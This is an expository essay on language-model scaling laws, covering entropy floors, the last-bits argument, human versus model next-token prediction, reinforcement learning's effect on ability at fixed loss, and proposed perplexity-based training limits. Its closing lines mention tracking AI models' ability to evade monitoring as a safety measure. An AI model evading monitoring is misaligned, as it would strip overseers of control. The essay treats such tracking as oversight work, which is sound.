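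Greater scale probably accounts for less than half of the growth in Claude's abilities in recent years. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated that growth, and expected that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations. The 2020 curves describe one kind of model, one corpus and one training method, with only the scale changing. Developers have since changed the models, the data and the training methods as well.

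Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate two of these changes. They took a public text collection and a published recipe for building and training a model from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Models trained on the 2025 collection needed a twelfth of the computation to match those trained on the 2019 one. Better recipes reduced the computation by a factor of 3.7.

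If these gains multiply, a training run in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the computation it would have needed in 2019, so a run of 230 PF-days could match a 2019 run of 10^4 PF-days. This can only be a rough guide to large models, because the biggest runs in the study used 10^19 operations, or about 0.12 PF-days. Patel and Han also had to compare models by their scores on simple question sets. They explain that comparing losses would have been unfair because they were varying the training text, and a model does better on test text that resembles its training text.

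The same difficulty affects any comparison between the models of 2020 and 2026. A company that adds more code to its training mixture will lower its model's loss on code, even if the model has learned nothing more about English. Some developers also train on synthetic text, written by other models. Moonshot had models rephrase part of Kimi K2's training text so that it could use the same facts several times in different words. In the 2020 data curve, D is the number of tokens drawn from a single natural source, and it is unclear how to count a paragraph and ten paraphrases of it.

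Developers also use far more text for each parameter. The published crossing has one token per parameter, and GPT-3 had 1.7. Llama 3.1 405B had 39, and the 7B model of Qwen2.5 had more than 2,000. Developers train small models on so much text because small models cost less to run. For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio depends on which parameters are counted. Kimi K2 has about 480 tokens for each active parameter but 15 for each parameter in total. Context windows have also grown, from 1,024 tokens in most of the 2020 experiments to 128,000 in Llama 3.1. Averaging the loss over longer passages lowers it even if the model is no better at using the first thousand tokens.

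### Which parts of the prediction can be judged?

The boldest part of the conjecture was that language models would reach their best possible performance at the crossing. This was wrong, even allowing for the tenfold margin of error that Kaplan and colleagues gave. On the outside estimate, GPT-4 had already used more than twice the compute at the upper end of that margin, and the loss of OpenAI's models has since fallen by another fifth. Better data and methods may explain most of that fall, but they could not have reduced the loss if GPT-4 had already reached the lowest loss possible on its test text.

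The more cautious claim, that the straight-line trends of 2020 had to bend somewhere, has held up better. OpenAI itself added a constant to the power law when it forecast GPT-4's loss. But every pure power law must fail for text with non-zero entropy, so this claim would hold wherever the crossing was predicted to be.

We still don't know whether the 2020 trends would have failed at 10^4 PF-days, and we probably never will. Testing this would require following the old rule and training a dense model with a trillion parameters on a few hundred billion tokens of web text. PaLM came closest, with half the parameters and more text. Since Chinchilla, developers would expect to get a better model from the same budget by training a smaller one on more text.

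The estimate of 1.7 nats for the entropy of WebText2 is also untested, because all the losses published since are for other text. Running a recent open model on WebText2 would take little compute, but the pages are from before 2020 and many are probably in the model's training data, so a loss well below 1.7 could come from memorization. A new sample of pages that Reddit users have linked to would avoid this, but the web has changed since 2020, and language models would have written some of those pages.

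## Does nearing the entropy floor mean that abilities stop improving?

The 2020 conjecture was about loss, and abilities need not level off at the same point, although readers cared about the conjecture mainly because they expected them to. Loss is an average over all tokens, and the tokens that depend on a difficult skill may be a tiny share of a text. Models also go through a second stage of training, which can improve their abilities without making them better at predicting text.

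### Small changes in loss, large changes in ability

Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a text depend on one skill, such as tracking what each character in a story knows. At each of these tokens, a model without the skill assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four continuations, one of which is right. A model with the skill assigns the right one a probability of 0.95. The two models predict all other tokens equally well.

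| Tokens | Share of text | Loss without the skill | Loss with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 2.006 | 2.006 |
| Dependent on the skill | 1% | 1.386 | 0.051 |
| Average | | 2.000 | 1.987 |

Going from guessing to near mastery of such a skill lowers the average loss by 0.013 nats, or 0.7%. Two otherwise identical runs in the 2020 experiments could differ by more than that. On the 2020 compute curve, only 14% more computation lowers the loss by the same amount. A model only 0.05 nats above the floor could still lack three skills of this kind, or more than 300 that each affect one token in 10,000.

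Gwern made this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* under the slogan "the last bits are deepest". A model first learns letter frequencies, then words, then which words occur together. Each step lowers the loss a lot because it helps with so much of the text, and the errors that remain are rare and hard to fix. In one of Gwern's examples, a model has to choose between "he" and "she" in a sentence about someone called Janelle eating ice cream. Guessing at random adds one bit of loss, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters, but any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Gwern estimated that subtler errors, such as forgetting that a character is alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

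Small errors also compound in long tasks. A model that gets each step of a 20-step calculation right 90% of the time completes the whole calculation correctly 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, although the loss on each step has fallen by less than 0.1 nats.

This arithmetic shows that a small fall in loss can come with a large gain in ability, but not whether the last improvements before the floor will be of that kind. A model could also lower its average loss by the same 0.013 nats by estimating slightly better how often writers use "however".

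### Image models that kept improving

Henighan and colleagues tested this in 2020 with models that had learned to predict 32-by-32-pixel pictures. They replaced each model's last layer with a new one that names the object in a picture, then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on labeled photographs from ImageNet. For comparison, they trained networks of the same sizes on the labeled photographs alone.

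The first stage of training hardly helped the smallest models. In the larger ones, the classification loss and the error rate both fell as a power law with model size and showed no floor, while networks trained only on labeled photographs overfitted. The power law continued far beyond 10 million parameters, where the loss on predicting pictures was already flattening. Henighan and colleagues concluded that the "last few bits" above the entropy floor contain a great deal of information about meaning.

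The models were further from the floor than that phrase suggests. According to the published fit, a model with 10 million parameters has a loss of 2.41 nats per color value, of which 0.21 is reducible. Making the model ten times as large lowers the total loss by only 2.3% but the reducible part by 26%. A picture has 3,072 color values, so the smaller model's reducible loss is about 650 nats per picture. By comparison, the name of one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories carries at most 6.9 nats of information.

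The experiment is therefore good evidence that the total loss can flatten while the reducible part keeps falling steadily. It is weaker evidence about models that have almost no reducible loss left, because Henighan and colleagues did not fine-tune the models for pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, which had come within a few nats of their floor. The result is still relevant to language because, by the refitted Chinchilla formula, about 8% of Chinchilla's loss was reducible, close to the 9% for the image model with 10 million parameters.

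### Where is human level on the loss curve?

A model that predicts text as well as a person might need a person's understanding, so readers tried to estimate where human performance falls on the scaling curve. Gwern put it at about 0.7 bits per character, a judgment based on Shannon's lower bound of 0.6, another researcher's estimate of 0.8 for very long texts, and a range of upper bounds from 1.3 up. Gwern rounded down because such experiments tend to underestimate how well people predict text. They use mostly formal prose, give participants little practice and include few passages that test reasoning.

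The reader who had asked thought this left a great deal of uncertainty. In the reader's view, GPT-3 might well have already beaten people at predicting text, since it must have learned how common every word is, which people don't know precisely.

In a footnote, Gwern tried a different method based on perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss in nats, or the number of equally likely options that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on one collection of text, and an estimate for people on another was 12. From these and a third benchmark, Gwern guessed that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a person. Halving GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats gives 0.86. The curve fitted to GPT-3's training runs reaches that loss at 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation. Gwern estimated that this much computation would cost about $10 trillion in 2020, falling to $1 billion by 2038.

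The calculation treats a ratio of perplexities as a ratio of losses. Perplexities of 20.5 and 12 correspond to losses of 3.02 and 2.48 nats, so the human loss would be 18% lower, not 50%. On the same curve, reducing the loss by 18% takes about 60 times as much computation as GPT-3.

Gwern's two baselines also contradict each other. At WebText2's average token length, 0.7 bits per character is 2.09 nats per token. The curve reaches that loss at about 80 PF-days, far less compute than GPT-3 used. But 0.86 nats per token is 0.29 bits per character, less than half of Shannon's lower bound. If the 1.7 nats per token at the crossing were the entropy of text, no person or machine could reach 0.86.

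Another reader on LessWrong converted GPT-3's loss to bits per character, assuming four characters per token, and got 0.62. A study of human prediction had estimated 0.65 to 1.10 for people, so by this calculation GPT-3 was already better than people at predicting text.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies when human-level AI might arrive, wrote that his timelines would lengthen if GPT-3 had already passed the human level at predicting text. He had worried that predicting internet text as well as a person might require human-level general intelligence, so GPT-4, 5 or 6 might have it once its loss reached the human level. If GPT-3 had passed that level without such intelligence, the theory was wrong, and even GPT-7 might have enormous blind spots. Gwern accepted the logic but thought GPT-3 was still well short of people. He objected that the comparison mixed different texts.

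### People and models on the same text

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared humans and language models directly in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They also rejected the human perplexity figure of 12, which came from a 2017 study in which people rated how human-like sentences sounded. They rejected it because the study had fitted a cubic curve to the ratings of weak models and extended it far beyond them.

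In the first experiment, 60 people guessed the next token in passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. After each guess, a website showed them the right token before they guessed the next one. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same collection, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still got only 26% to 32% right.

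Part of the gap may exist because people aren't used to working with tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. They also cite an experiment with a podcast transcript in which the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

A first guess ignores the rest of a predictor's probabilities, so the second experiment estimated perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues asked 54 people for odds. Each participant saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, the true one, y, and another, x, produced by the smallest GPT-2 model. They then chose how likely each was to be the true one. Let r(x, y) be how many times as likely as y they considered x. The probabilities of all tokens add up to one, so the probability they gave to y is

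h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The researchers estimated this sum from about ten candidates per passage, with larger weights for candidates that GPT-2 seldom produces.

People scored worse than the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. This result is weaker than the first because it covers only 120 tokens and some participants found the scoring confusing. People are also bad at stating odds, so their scores may reflect that difficulty as well as their knowledge of language.

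Together, the experiments make it very likely that models became better than people, on average, at predicting text before GPT-3, when the models still lacked most human abilities. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones and may need facts that no single person remembers.

Kokotajlo was therefore right that predicting web text as well as a person does not require human-level intelligence. But the last-bits argument still holds, because a model can make up for a missing skill by predicting other tokens better. In the earlier example, suppose people have the skill and the model does not, but the model's loss is 0.05 nats lower than theirs on the other 99% of tokens. The model's average loss is then 0.036 nats lower than theirs, even though it still guesses on the tokens that require the skill.

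### Could the important abilities come too late?

The last-bits argument can also support pessimism about scaling. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, agreed with the enthusiasts that the loss could keep falling towards the entropy of text. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large fraction of all human abilities, since text includes advanced textbooks, debates between economists and translations between any two languages. But nostalgebraist rejected another claim that the enthusiasts' case required, that models would become smarter fast enough along the way to matter.

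Most of the abilities that people associate with general intelligence might depend on the last small reduction in loss before the entropy floor, a difference too small to measure without vastly larger test sets. A model could then come very close to the floor without being generally intelligent, and the remaining progress might take 100 tenfold increases in computation instead of one. A model has less evidence to learn a skill from when the tokens that depend on it are rarer.

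Enthusiasts replied that scale had already made models smarter, because GPT-3 could do things that GPT-2 could not. Gwern asked what another 30% fall in loss would bring if GPT-3 had gained so much from a fall of about 50%. The 50% figure comes from comparing GPT-2's loss in bits (3.32) with GPT-3's in nats (1.73). In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.30, so the fall was only 25%. This correction strengthens the enthusiasts' argument, because it means a smaller fall in loss brought the same gains.

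But nostalgebraist also doubted how large the gains were. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 mainly with prompts, which are instructions or solved examples placed before a question. A better score may mean that a model is better at the task, or only better at identifying the task from the prompt. nostalgebraist trusted fine-tuning more, because it directly trains a model to use what it has learned. On most tasks, GPT-3 with prompts did only about as well as a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a Google model one five-hundredth its size. Either the prompts failed to bring out much of GPT-3's ability, or the extra size had added little.

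nostalgebraist expected larger models to be highly useful but "smart" in no way that GPT-2 was not, and to remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning. When the essay appeared in November 2021, four months after its writing, nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it.

The forecast that reasoning abilities would emerge only with the last small reductions in loss was wrong. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports Pachocki's account that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged once the loss of OpenAI's models fell below 0.8. GPT-3.5's loss was 0.99, so a fall of about a fifth was enough. The later models had also gone through much more reinforcement learning, so this doesn't fully vindicate the enthusiasts.

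### Perplexity as a limit on ability

Pachocki based his November 2026 proposal on the link between loss and ability. In his view, most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large dataset. He therefore argues that developers should track progress in prediction.

He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal at length. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732, so that range began only 4% lower. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than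 people AI can get*, reports that eight days after the proposal, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

The proposal treats a fall of a few percent in the loss as a possible danger, in line with the last-bits argument. It also shares that argument's main weakness, which is that nobody can tell from the loss which abilities will come next. thezvi quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

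Among models with similar training, loss can predict ability very well. Henighan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on mathematical problems and found that those with the same loss on the training problems did about equally well on harder ones, so larger models did better only because their loss was lower.

Comparing different companies' models is harder because their tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so they would look closer to any common limit than OpenAI's. Measuring loss per character on shared text would remove most of this problem, but it would not address Kaplan's main objection, that the loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

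### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answer. A program or another model then scores it, for example by running any code in the answer or checking the final number. Training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

None of this rewards a model for predicting what people write. A model may learn to try several methods, check its steps and start again after a mistake, although published solutions seldom show such work. It can then solve many more problems without predicting ordinary web pages any better. Its pretraining loss also stays the same, because developers measure it earlier.

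*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists Kaplan's examples, which show how large the effect can be. The right-hand column is an index of general ability called AECI.

| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

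Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of abilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. It notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. thezvi infers from the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. Abilities can therefore grow for years with little improvement in the loss.

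Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates what share of progress would continue if perplexity could fall no further. The study covers 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than its training data, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula that predicts Epoch AI's index from this loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their improvement did not depend on lower loss (95% interval: 35% to 75%).

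If the same holds for closed models, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by at most half. Ivanov isn't sure it does, particularly if the cap left developers no other way to improve their models. Results for web text and code were similar, which is some evidence against the worry that OpenAI's figures reflect only its growing focus on code.

According to oaoage, Kaplan also objected that developers could move the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, whose perplexity would be infinite however capable it was. Kaplan's other objection was that a cap could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous. If that happened, abilities at a fixed loss would probably grow faster than they did in Ivanov's sample, where developers were free to improve both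 loss and abilities. Kaplan would instead track several things, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.
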